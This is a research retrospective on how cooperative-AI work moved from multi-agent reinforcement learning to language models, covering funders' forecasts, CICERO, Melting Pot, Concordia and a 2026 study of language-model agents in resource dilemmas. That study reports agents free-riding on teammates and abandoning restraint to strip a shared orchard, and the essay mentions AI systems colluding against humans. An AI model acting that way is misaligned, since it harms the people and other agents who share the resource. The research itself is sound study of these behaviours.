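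The bias also affects which old remarks people notice. Researchers in 2020 made many passing suggestions about what might work better than reinforcement learning, and anyone looking back will pick out the ones that came true. For a remark to be good evidence of foresight, the researcher should have predicted in advance that pretrained language models would become the agents people deploy, and given that outcome a probability or at least ranked it above the alternatives. The remark counts for more if the researcher moved time or money because of it. A vague remark counts for little, because someone who gave the change a 5 per cent chance could have written it as easily as someone who gave it 50 per cent.

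### The record of reinforcement learning

By 2020, learning by trial and error had produced programs that beat top players at several very hard games. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone by playing against itself. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a five-a-side battle game with about 20,000 decisions per match. The program's five players had to work as a team. Later that year, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of the human players on StarCraft II's official ladder. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker. It also learned by playing against itself, but it used a method from game theory called regret minimisation, so it is weaker evidence for deep reinforcement learning in particular.

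No other method matched reinforcement learning's record of producing agents. Hand-written programs were far behind the best humans at Go and StarCraft. Planning ahead requires an accurate model of the world, which is easy to get for chess but hard for most other tasks. A program that only imitates recorded human play tends to play worse than the best humans.

However, each of these programs could play only the games it had trained on, and it needed so much practice that only a fast simulator could supply it. None did ordinary work such as booking a trip or repairing software. A researcher who expected reinforcement learning from scratch to produce the agents companies would one day deploy was therefore extrapolating far beyond these results.

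AlphaStar and the 2016 version of AlphaGo did not start from scratch either. Both began by imitating records of human games, then improved through reinforcement learning. AlphaZero showed that a program could master Go without human records, but DeepMind still used them for StarCraft, which is much messier. This was a hint that a large store of human behaviour might be a better starting point than random moves, and text is the largest such store.

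### What language models could do, and what they could not

In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that language models improve in a remarkably regular way as they grow. They measured a model's error by how improbable it finds the actual next word of a text, on a logarithmic scale. Provided that data and computing power are not the bottleneck, the error *L* depends on the number of adjustable parameters *N* roughly as

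*L* ∝ *N*^(−0.076).

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold therefore cut the error by about 16 per cent. People could use this formula to forecast how well a larger model would predict text, but not which tasks it could do or whether it could act as an agent.

OpenAI announced GPT-3 four months later. According to *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020), it had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2, and learned from about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 25 times as much text as GPT-2. By the formula, the extra parameters alone should have cut the error by about 30 per cent. More strikingly, GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training, which small RL agents could not do. In most cases it still did worse than earlier models trained on just one task.

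A language model is also closer to being an agent than it may seem. An agent's policy can assign a probability to each possible action, and a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far. If the text describes a situation and the next words name an action, the model is a policy. But its probabilities reflect what people would be likely to write next, which need not be an action that achieves anything. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, noted this limitation and said that useful language systems, such as virtual assistants, might be better thought of as "taking goal-directed actions" than as just making predictions.

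GPT-3 had other weaknesses as an agent. It had learned from text alone and could not see a game screen. It could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, or about two tokens for each step of a 1,000-step episode of Clean Up. It also lost track of its own statements. *Word meaning in minds and machines* cites a made-up news story in which GPT-3 wrote that a church was facing the second split in its history, then described a third. OpenAI also kept a waiting list for access until November 2021, so outside researchers could not count on being able to experiment with the model.

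By April 2021, public evidence showed that pretrained language models could act in a simulated world if trained to. *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers* (2021) further trained such models on expert demonstrations of household chores in ALFWorld, a simulation. The main model completed 57 per cent of tasks that differed from those in its training and that people had described in their own words. A model trained on only 1.2 per cent of the demonstrations achieved 76 per cent of the main model's performance on one test and 63 per cent on another, which suggests that pretraining had already supplied much of what it needed. The paper also reports that CALM, an earlier language model that suggests actions in text-based games, could not produce valid actions in ALFWorld.

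This work appeared a month before the *Nature* comment on cooperative AI and three months before Melting Pot. It did not study cooperation, because its household agent acted alone and had nobody else's interests to consider, but it weakened the argument that only reinforcement learning could produce agents.

### Critch's low score

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, published a month before the founding proposal of December 2020, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2020) scored ten research areas by how much they would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Multi-agent reinforcement learning got 2 out of 10 for helpfulness and 6 for educational value, meaning how much researchers would learn from working on it. Interpretability and accountability got the highest helpfulness scores, at 8 each. Critch called all the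 scores "entirely subjective".

Critch gave MARL a low score because he thought its most likely use was to help companies deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines, which might endanger society. He saw the most promise in work on getting separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since this could prevent destructive conflicts between such fleets, but even that work might help machines cooperate or collude at the expense of humans. He gave MARL a higher educational score because researchers who train several agents together see for themselves how hard it is to make them behave well. His examples of highly educational work included LOLA and the 2018 paper that introduced the Cleanup game.

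Critch expected MARL to keep growing, because interacting agents supply one another with ever-changing training tasks, and he gave it a neglect score of zero for 2030. He did not predict that another kind of AI would overtake it. He also did not object to the problem that cooperative AI set out to solve, since he believed that most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries would come from the complex behaviour of many interacting systems.

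A funder who followed these scores would not have backed language models either. Critch gave only 1 out of 10 to preference learning, the study of how to train machines on human preferences, because he thought companies would develop it anyway to sell products. It later became central to turning language models into assistants. He did predict that it would take off in the 2020s and 2030s, and compared his worry about this to his worry about deep learning in 2011. The forecast was specific and good, but he did not connect it with the agents used in cooperation research. He came closest when he remarked in passing that new learning paradigms might supersede reinforcement learning.

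The replies to Critch's post were also mostly about priorities. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, commented that he would rank the areas differently, including MARL, though he had not thought about it deeply. He also questioned how much of the problem called for new technical research. He argued that if each AI system reliably served its user, such systems could represent people in markets and democracies, and firms and governments could use them within existing institutions. Another commenter, Sammy Martin, replied that studying RL agents in social dilemmas might reveal a damaging form of coordination that future AI would share, in time for regulators to prevent it. That is a reasonable defence of the research if its lessons transfer to later kinds of agent.

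Another reader replied with their own table, scoring MARL 1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 4 for educational value. The reader said they made up the numbers on the spot from intuition, and gave no reason for the MARL scores. The table also includes ratings of how neglected each area was in 2022, so the reply presumably dates from that year and is weak evidence of what people believed in 2020.

### Shah's alternative

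Rohin Shah came closest to foreseeing the change. He worked at DeepMind but wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter in a personal capacity, and in a 2021 issue he reviewed the *Nature* comment. Shah felt best about its proposal to build AI that helps people cooperate with each other. For cooperation between AI systems, the comment promoted multi-agent reinforcement learning, which he called "plausible but not obvious". He could imagine that a better approach would be to pretrain a large language model and then finetune it on human judgements to make it cooperative.

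The method Shah had in mind already existed for other purposes. In September 2020, OpenAI had published an experiment in which people compared pairs of summaries, a second network learned to predict their choices, and the language model was then trained by reinforcement learning to write summaries that this network scored highly. The same issue of the Alignment Newsletter covered Muppet, a project that gave pretrained language models an intermediate round of training on about 50 tasks, which improved their results on the target task, especially when data for it were scarce. Shah was extending published results to a new goal, and any well-read funder could have done the same.

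Still, he offered the idea as one guess among several and gave no probability. He was discussing how best to make AI cooperative, not predicting which systems companies would deploy. He wrote that he was most excited about working out which research bets were best. His doubt about the experimental system was correct and well aimed, and it was a good reason to ask for a comparison, but it was too tentative as a forecast to have justified abandoning reinforcement learning.

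### What a well-informed funder should have believed

At the end of 2020, a funder was right to think that reinforcement learning had the best record of producing agents. There was much weaker evidence that the agents people eventually used would learn from scratch in a single small world, since even the famous programs had not moved beyond their games and some had started from human data. A funder should therefore have seen training from scratch as the part of the plan most likely to fail. Shah's alternative changed the starting point of training but could still use reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had when training its summariser.

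None of the recorded doubts included a probability that pretrained language models would become the main basis for deployed agents. A fair estimate at the end of 2020 might have been one in four within five years, rising to perhaps one in three by the summer of 2021, after the ALFWorld results. These figures are rough judgements, and hindsight may well have pushed them up. But 2 or 3 per cent would have been too low given GPT-3's flexibility and the steady improvement of language models with size, and 80 per cent too high given how badly they still acted without special training.

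The speed of the change was harder to foresee than its direction. Even specialists in language were unprepared for ChatGPT at the end of 2022, according to interviews reposted in *Mo Putera's Shortform*. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that many of the problems his colleagues were working on disappeared "in a day", and that a leading conference a week later was full of dread and confusion. R. Thomas McCoy said that ChatGPT had eliminated entire types of research. These admissions of surprise deserve some weight, even though memories can mislead, because hindsight bias usually makes people remember having known all along. However, they concern research on language, and a funder in 2021 did not need to predict the month to take the possibility of language-model agents seriously.

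The same funder should have expected that findings about incentives would survive a change in technology better than trained networks or rankings of algorithms would. A research agenda that Critch had co-written earlier in 2020 already suggested studying social dilemmas in whatever kind of AI was leading in a given year or decade, and looking to game theory and economics for methods that would outlast any one kind.

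## When did researchers switch, and could they have switched sooner?

The Center on Long-Term Risk left the clearest record of a group changing its experimental system, because it regularly published reviews and plans. It aims to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale and expects conflict between powerful AI systems to be one of the main causes. It took up reinforcement learning, and later language models, to pursue that aim.

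### The Center on Long-Term Risk

In 2021, Jesse Clifton, who led this work, wrote that the Center on Long-Term Risk had begun building a repository of algorithms and learning environments to help others do similar research. He expected research on multi-agent systems to be useful in three ways: by drawing attention to neglected problems, by building expertise that few people in AI safety had, and by producing insights that could directly inform the design of advanced AI. Only the third depends on small RL agents resembling later systems, and Clifton's two examples of such insights came from theory. One was the surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that an agent adopts so that threats will target it instead of what the agent really cares about. The other was a procedure for agreeing on an explicit model of the agents' situation before they bargain.

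Clifton doubted that the algorithm in a working paper he had written with his colleague Maxime Riché had much real-world use. He thought the paper's value lay in illustrating strategic problems and in helping the two of them "skill-up in MARL".

Language models first appear in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, published before 27 February 2022. The team listed "exploring possibilities" for using them last among four topics in its technical work on cooperative AI, after normative disagreement, mutual transparency between agents, and the origins of preferences that lead to conflict. The Center also advised the Swiss donor behind the Cooperative AI Foundation. That donor had put money into Anthropic, a new company founded by people who had worked on GPT-3, partly on the Center's recommendation. The Center's staff therefore had a practical reason to follow language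 models before they ran experiments on any.

By the end of 2022, the team had put evaluating language models first in its plans for the next year. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) gives two reasons. First, the Center saw strong arguments that anyone hoping to influence advanced AI should experiment on existing systems, and it cited Ajeya Cotra's March 2021 essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Second, it needed a way to measure cooperation before it could tell whether an intervention made a model more cooperative. The Center also wanted to be able to detect when models had become capable of engaging in catastrophic conflict.

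Neither reason is a criticism of the earlier work with small RL agents. Money may also have been a factor, since the Center had just cut its 2023 budget by 30 per cent and querying an existing model is cheap, but the Center did not link the switch to the budget cut.

### The first dataset

In March 2023, Chan, Riché and Clifton published *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, in which they tried to produce many short stories that each had the structure of a particular game. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and three others, which involved proposing how to divide something with another person, accepting or refusing such a proposal, and choosing a punishment for someone who has broken an agreement. Alan Chan and Clifton had conceived the project with Julian Stastny, the lead author of the 2021 study of clashing conventions.

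The game's structure mattered because the sensible choice depends on it, but it had proved hard to write stories around numerical payoffs. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers therefore asked writers to explain in words why each story met the game's conditions. One condition was that a party who defects gains at the other's expense.

Even so, the writing went badly. Paid human writers produced 80 Prisoner's Dilemmas, and the researchers rejected 34, some because they were really Chicken or Stag Hunt and others because they were too confusing to follow. More than half of the remaining 46 needed heavy editing. A version of GPT-3 wrote another 400, of which paid reviewers accepted 136. When the researchers rechecked a sample, they disagreed with the reviewers on 85 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with about 30 per cent for the other games. The published dataset of 786 scenarios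 includes all 136 machine-written dilemmas, most of which are flawed if that error rate holds. The 46 human-written ones are more trustworthy because the researchers checked each of them.

In the scenarios that survived, larger versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions divided things equally, chose proportionate punishments and cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma more often than smaller ones. Small RL agents usually ended up defecting, so these models had a very different starting point. The versions without instruction training and UnifiedQA, another model, mostly showed no trend with size.

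The models were much less impressive as strategists. They did not behave significantly differently when the text described an endlessly repeated relationship rather than a single meeting, although cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be in a player's interest only when the game is repeated. The largest model cooperated less when prompted to act as a game theorist, so it could imitate strategic reasoning on request. Chan and colleagues also held 36 conversations in which a model advised one of the parties. Its first advice was cooperative in 29 of them, and it changed its recommendation in only 12 after they argued against it. It resisted even when they told it the other party was an enemy.

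In all of this, the models only gave advice about stories. Their choices had no consequences for them, and no co-player responded. Chan and colleagues called the work a snapshot and wanted to see a language model act in an environment of its own.

In his review of 2023, Clifton reported that the Center and outside collaborators had developed Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of a negotiation game designed for research on cooperation, and used it to test several language models. The Center had also run cheap exploratory tests on GPT-4 and Claude. Clifton was unsure how much his team could learn from these models about the future systems he cared about, but he wanted it to have practice in evaluation before those systems arrived. He had valued his work with small RL agents partly for the same reason.

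The switch was complete by early 2025. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* assign most of its research effort to experiments with language models, partly to make it easier to work with leading AI companies. One of three candidates for its main topic was how models behave in long interactions with one another. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, the Center instead chose to study how models acquire undesirable personas.

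After switching from small networks to pretrained models, researchers kept studying one older question and kept using reinforcement learning as a training method. In 2021, Clifton had asked whether some kinds of multi-agent training might give AI systems a preference for harming others. In 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk was investigating whether a model trained by reinforcement learning in zero-sum games becomes spiteful elsewhere.

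### DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation

DeepMind's researchers published less about their reasons. A year after Melting Pot 2.0, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) introduced Concordia, a library for simulating social life with language models, in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. Five of the paper's ten authors had also worked on Melting Pot 2.0. Vezhnevets and colleagues argued that earlier social science simulations were too abstract to be very useful, and that language models would bring common sense, cultural knowledge and the ability to talk. One section of the paper is about why Concordia's agents are not reinforcement learners, and another is about running sequential social dilemmas with them.

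Vezhnevets and colleagues were arguing for a new tool for social science and for testing digital services. They did not present it as a replacement for Melting Pot, and they acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on how to interpret such simulations. Google DeepMind was also helping to run the Melting Pot contest in 2023, so its two lines of work overlapped.

The change is visible in the Cooperative AI Foundation's grants. The foundation has published short summaries of twelve grants awarded up to December 2024 and five from the following round. The table shows how many summaries mention language models and how many mention either multi-agent learning or multi-agent reinforcement learning.

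| Year the project began | Grants | Language models | Multi-agent learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2024 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 2025 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the 2024 projects count in both columns. The first language-model grant was $450,000 for a project on negotiation and deception in conversation, more than three times the $134,175 for the Melting Pot contest that year. The zero for 2025 is misleading because one of those three grants went to the Center on Long-Term Risk for research on spite and similar goals. The grant summary mentions only "a model", but the Center's experiments by then used language models. The foundation had also made four grants in 2025 that it had not yet described. With such small numbers, the table supports only the modest conclusion that the foundation added language models to its portfolio without dropping multi-agent learning,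 and that much of its money went to theory and other work that mentions neither.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's leaders expected to change course. In December 2023, its research director, Lewis Hammond, told AI safety researchers in a talk, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), that the world had not yet seen many advanced multi-agent systems but soon would. He also announced plans for a negotiation contest between language models. The foundation's next contest, which Tilli (2025) lists in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, used Concordia instead of Melting Pot. In its 2024 strategy, published that September, the foundation expected its approach to change quickly as AI did. It planned to fund a broad range of activities first, to learn what worked, and then make "bolder bets on promising solutions". This policy was sensible for a funder that could not tell which experimental system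 would last, but it came nearly two years after ChatGPT, when the direction of change was already clear.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* warned applicants for the next round more specifically that research is less likely to stay relevant if it depends heavily on properties of existing systems that will probably change. This applies to measuring the quirks of one version of GPT-3 as much as to ranking small networks by their scores.

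The Cooperative AI Foundation made a bolder commitment in June 2026. With Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government research agency, it offered up to $10 million for research on the risks of large populations of AI agents with different owners. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* still lists testbeds among its four priorities, but the examples are now virtual marketplaces and workflows that span several organisations.

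### What CICERO could do in 2022

Whether these groups could have moved sooner depends on what language models could do as agents. The best evidence from 2022 is CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Before each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, and then all move at once. Promises are not binding, but a player can seldom advance without someone else's support, so the game combines cooperation and conflict. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, a team of 26 at Meta, described CICERO in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published online on 22 November 2022.

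CICERO chose its moves by planning and used a language model to talk about them. The planner first estimated what each player was likely to do, given the board and the conversations so far. To do this, it assumed that player *i* picks a policy π*ᵢ* that maximises

*uᵢ*(π*ᵢ*, π₋*ᵢ*) − λ *D*(π*ᵢ* ‖ τ*ᵢ*).

Here *uᵢ* is the player's expected value when the others play π₋*ᵢ*, and τ*ᵢ* is a prediction of what a human would do in that position, learned from human games. *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy departs from that prediction, and λ sets how heavily departures are penalised. The best policy gives each action *a* a probability proportional to τ*ᵢ*(*a*) exp(*Qᵢ*(*a*)/λ), where *Qᵢ*(*a*) is the action's expected value. Suppose humans choose one move 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, but the second has an expected value 0.1 higher. The planner assigns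 the second move a probability of about 23 per cent with λ = 0.1, and about 76 per cent with λ = 0.03.

CICERO learned its estimates of value through reinforcement learning, by playing against itself with the same penalty to keep its play close to human habits. Bakhtin and colleagues needed the penalty because an earlier agent, trained without human data, was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people, whose conventions it did not share. Stastny and colleagues had found the same clash of conventions on a far smaller scale in the concert game.

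CICERO chose a move for itself and a desired move for its partner, then passed both to its language model as an "intent". The team had fine-tuned this 2.7-billion-parameter model on nearly 13 million messages from about 40,000 online games. The model wrote a message to match the intent, and filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or revealed too much.

Between August and October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents. It ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

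The language model could not have done this alone. Diplomacy experts rated unfiltered messages that three versions of the model wrote for 126 game situations. The table shows the percentage of messages that passed each test.

| Information given to the language model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9 | 76.2 | 20.6 |
| Conversation and board | 84.1 | 83.3 | 29.4 |
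| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3 | 92.9 | 37.3 |

When the model had only the conversation to work from, more than a third of its messages contradicted the state of the game, even though it had already been trained on Diplomacy conversations. Even the full system considered only a message's effect on the current turn, not its effect on a relationship over the rest of the game.

CICERO therefore shows that a language-model agent could handle mixed motives among people by the autumn of 2022. But building it took a large team, a huge archive of human games and a lot of reinforcement learning, and it could play only Diplomacy. The Center on Long-Term Risk, with about fourteen full-time staff for all its activities, could not have built anything similar. The project also supports starting from human data instead of from scratch, but not the view that reinforcement learning had been a mistake.

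### How late were they?

The length of the delay depends on when language-model agents became usable. An early date is April 2021, when researchers published the household agent described in the previous section, but that agent acted alone and needed special training. A later date is November 2022, when CICERO appeared. For groups that could only prompt somebody else's model, a more realistic date is spring 2023, when GPT-4 came out and researchers first filled a small simulated town with prompted agents.

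| Dated step | Months after April 2021 | Months after November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk plans to explore language models (by February 2022) | 10 | 9 months before |
| Center on Long-Term Risk publishes its dataset (March 2023) | 23 | 4 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation's first language-model grant (during 2023) | 21 to 32 | 2 to 13 |
| DeepMind publishes Concordia (December 2023) | 32 | 13 |
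| Cooperative AI Foundation's contest uses Concordia (December 2024) | 44 | 25 |

The Center on Long-Term Risk was hardly late. It could have tested the original GPT-3 in 2021 if it had obtained access. But it would probably have learned little, because the trend towards cooperation appeared only in models trained to follow instructions. OpenAI made those its standard models in January 2022, about when the Center put language models on its list.

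DeepMind was better placed to switch early because it had its own language model, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which it announced in December 2021. A small team there could probably have started on language-based social dilemmas in 2022, a year or more before Concordia appeared. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers elsewhere had been training agents to negotiate in words since 2017, using collections of human dialogues. Those agents were narrow, but they show that studies of mixed motives could include language.

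The Cooperative AI Foundation could probably have switched about a year sooner. It could have given a larger share of its 2023 grants to work on language models and held the Concordia contest, or something like it, a year earlier. The tool needed for that contest did not exist until the end of 2023, so the foundation would have had to pay for one itself.

These estimates use publication dates, which usually come months after the work starts. They are weakest for DeepMind. Its researchers explained why they wanted language models, but not whether they had considered them earlier or whether managers, access to models or doubts about reliability held them back. The foundation's grants reflect the proposals it received as well as its own preferences. A group that tried language models in 2021, found them useless and went back to reinforcement learning may have left no public record of it, so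 the available evidence probably makes an early switch look easier than it was. Even the Center on Long-Term Risk, which was unusually open about its plans, said it had not shared most of its 2022 research with its intended audience.

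## Which environments and evaluation methods are still used?

Researchers who switched to language models kept some of their earlier tools. A testbed like Melting Pot combines software, environment designs such as the rules of Clean Up, and procedures for testing agents, and any of these can stay in use without the others. Researchers still use the software, mostly with small RL agents, but the designs and procedures have had more influence on tests of language models.

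### Melting Pot's software

Google DeepMind still offers Melting Pot as a free download but has almost stopped developing it. The latest release dates from 19 December 2024, according to *dm-meltingpot*, a record on Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software. In the year to August 2025, bots proposed 43 of the 44 changes to the code, mostly routine updates to software it depends on. The last new game world arrived in December 2022. Later releases made installation easier, added the scenarios and results of the 2023 contest, and fixed errors, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*. Two of the errors were in the contest itself, where one Clean Up scenario used the wrong bot and one scenario in the territory game duplicated another.

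In their introduction to Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues wrote that they planned to maintain and extend it in the coming years. They have maintained it, but apart from adding contest material, they stopped extending it within 18 months of the first release.

People still use Melting Pot. Ecosyste.ms counted 1,283 downloads in a month in the late summer of 2025, though automated systems also download packages, so the number of researchers is presumably much smaller. Seven people had reported problems with the software in the previous year. New papers also use it. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) describes training RL agents in six Melting Pot worlds alongside pretrained teammates. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) is about computer game characters with distinct personas, a topic far from Melting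 Pot's intended purpose. Its experiments used three Melting Pot worlds to test whether a character's behaviour revealed its persona. In Clean Up, a matching method identified the correct persona from ten options 69 per cent of the time.

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) reports on small language models trained in Melting Pot's own versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. SocialJax (2025) is a faster alternative that reimplements the main environments in a framework suited to parallel simulation.

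### An early test with language models

*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, March 2024) tested agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Commons Harvest. The models could not process the game's images, so the researchers first described the orchard as a grid of symbols. When the models had trouble reasoning about positions in the grid, the researchers wrote a program that described each nearby object in a sentence with its coordinates.

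The models chose high-level actions, such as going to a position, exploring or immobilising another player, and ordinary code carried out the individual steps. Each agent also had a long-term memory and separate routines for perceiving, planning and reflecting, which Mosquera and colleagues adapted from the prompted agents that populated a simulated town in 2023. In some simulations, three of these agents shared the orchard with two bots trained by reinforcement learning, which harvested unsustainably and attacked nearby players. To do well as a group, the language-model agents had to leave the last apple on each tree and drive off any player that took it.

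The agents tended to cooperate, but their actions did not reflect a clear understanding of how to do so effectively. Mosquera and colleagues concluded that such agents needed a more robust architecture. The test is weak evidence about cooperation because an agent that misjudges where things are can ruin an orchard by accident. It did show that language models could be used in Melting Pot if someone wrote software to translate for them.

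### Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) is a much more demanding test. It keeps the dilemmas of Clean Up and Commons Harvest but adds rules that change from one episode to the next and that agents must discover for themselves.

In the new Clean Up, called OpenCleanup, players need tools to clean the river. They make a tool by picking up two basic tools in the right order. There are four kinds of basic tool, which make 16 ordered pairs, and only seven of these do anything. Five each clear light waste of a particular colour, one turns dark waste into medium waste, and one turns medium waste into light waste. Since any of the 16 pairs can have any of the seven effects, there are 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 = 57,657,600 possible sets of rules. In OpenHarvest, apples come in five colours and pass through three stages of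 ripeness. For each colour, hidden rules determine which stage is worth most and which stage grows back fastest after picking. This gives 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible sets of rules.

Guo and colleagues tested eight language models in teams of five copies of the same model. Each episode consisted of five trials of up to 400 steps, with the same map and hidden rules throughout. They ran each model in each game with three seeds, each a random draw of a map and rules. At every step, each agent received a text map of the 11-by-11 grid of squares around it, its notes, and a record of its own experience, then chose a single move. Agents could not communicate. After each trial, each agent condensed its notes into a short list of lessons for the next.

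The agents were told in their instructions that cleaning helps everyone and that a patch of apples picked bare never recovers during the trial, so they did not have to discover the dilemmas. Each agent was also told that only the apples it ate itself would count. The experiment therefore measures how models behave when given a selfish goal, and is weaker evidence of how they would behave without one.

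In OpenCleanup, almost every team earned more in the second trial than in the first, because the agents no longer spent so long testing tools. In the first trial, teams of GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ate their first apple at about step 145. In later trials, they did so at about step 74. For several models, however, the improvement faded. Guo and colleagues looked for the reason in how each team divided the cleaning. If agent *i* does a share *sᵢ* of its team's cleaning, the effective number of cleaners is

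1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*₅²).

The result is 5 if all five agents do the same amount and 1 if one agent does it all. If one agent does 60 per cent and the other four do 10 per cent each, the result is 2.5. This number fell over the trials for nearly every model.

A fall could reflect either free-riding or a team learning to divide the work, so the researchers also checked how much each team cleaned in total. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's open model Gemma 4 kept cleaning and earning, which suggests specialisation. Teams of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned and earned less in later trials, which suggests free-riding. In the second trial of one GPT-6 Luna episode, one agent ate 39 apples without going near the river, while a teammate cleared 49 squares of waste and ate nothing.

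In OpenHarvest, every team exhausted the orchard in every trial. The table gives the results for teams of identical agents. Its second column is the share of the hidden apple values that agents knew by the end of the fifth trial, and its third is the share of apples they picked at the most valuable stage.

| Model | Values known (%) | Picked at best stage (%) | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
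| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76 | 72 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78 | 52 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 46 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63 | 42 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76 | 37 | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73 | 37 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69 | 37 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71 | 35 | 8.3 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had equal knowledge, but Claude earned 50% more because it waited for apples to reach their best stage and left some to regrow. But its orchards lasted longest in the second trial and died sooner in later ones. After the first trial, one Claude agent wrote that it should never take the last three apples of a patch. From the third trial on, nearly all the Claude agents concluded that restraint was not worthwhile. One, whose rivals were four copies of the same model, wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

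### One cooperator among four others

Guo and colleagues then built mixed teams in which five different models each controlled one agent. In OpenCleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. But Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow when others took them. The orchard died as fast as it did with the weaker models, and Claude's earnings fell to their level.

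Guo and colleagues' payoff measurements suggest why the two games came out differently. They repeated the social dilemma check that Hughes and colleagues used in 2018. To make agents cooperate or defect, they only had to add a few sentences to the instructions rather than change the game. These sentences told some copies of GPT-6 Luna to care about the group and others to care only about their own score.

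In OpenHarvest, selfish agents earned more than cooperators whatever the others did, so both fear and greed were present. In OpenCleanup, there was greed but no fear. Apples grow only if somebody cleans, so a lone cooperator earned more than a selfish agent on a team where nobody cooperated. Claude's persistence in OpenCleanup therefore does not necessarily mean that it was more generous than the other models. It may just have been more willing to clean when cleaning also benefited itself.

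The results come from three seeds, each covering one map and one set of rules out of tens of millions. Each mixed team had only one Claude agent, so the finding that a single cooperator can sustain the public good comes from three episodes with one model. Cost is presumably one reason for using so few seeds, since an episode can take 10,000 model calls (five agents, five trials, 400 steps). The broad result that every team stripped the orchard is fairly safe because it held for eight models, but the order of the six models that earned between 8.3 and 9.3 is not reliable.

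The models played much better than those tested in 2024, and could now work from a text map and move one square at a time. Mosquera and colleagues saw agents that seemed willing to cooperate but lacked the skill. By 2026, the strongest model correctly stated the rule for preserving the orchard, but abandoned it because of what the other players were doing. This failure is much closer to the problem Commons Harvest was designed to pose.

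### Concordia

The testing procedure moved further from its origins. Concordia, the library that DeepMind introduced in December 2023, uses text instead of a grid. An agent reads a description of its situation, consults its memories and writes in ordinary language what it tries to do, such as offering a merchant a coin and a half for some bruised apples. A separate language model, called the game master, determines what happens and describes to the agents what they can observe. This repeats until the scene ends.

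Concordia was the basis of a public contest in the autumn of 2024, which the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe how they adapted Melting Pot's test with unfamiliar partners:

1. They separated the world from its inhabitants, as in Melting Pot, and kept the word "substrate" for the world. There were five. In one, merchants haggled over fruit. In another, workers decided whether to join a strike that would raise everyone's wages but cost the strikers a day's pay. The others were about friends choosing a pub, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.
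2. They filled each world with background players who followed recognisable human strategies, such as naive altruism, stubbornness or cooperating only if others did.
3. They ran each scenario in Melting Pot's resident or visitor mode, with copies of the agent under test in the majority or the minority.
4. They kept the final scenarios secret. Teams practised on public ones for two months, then submitted an agent that faced 14 scenarios with new settings and new co-players.
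5. They scored each agent on its own returns, but designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for others too.

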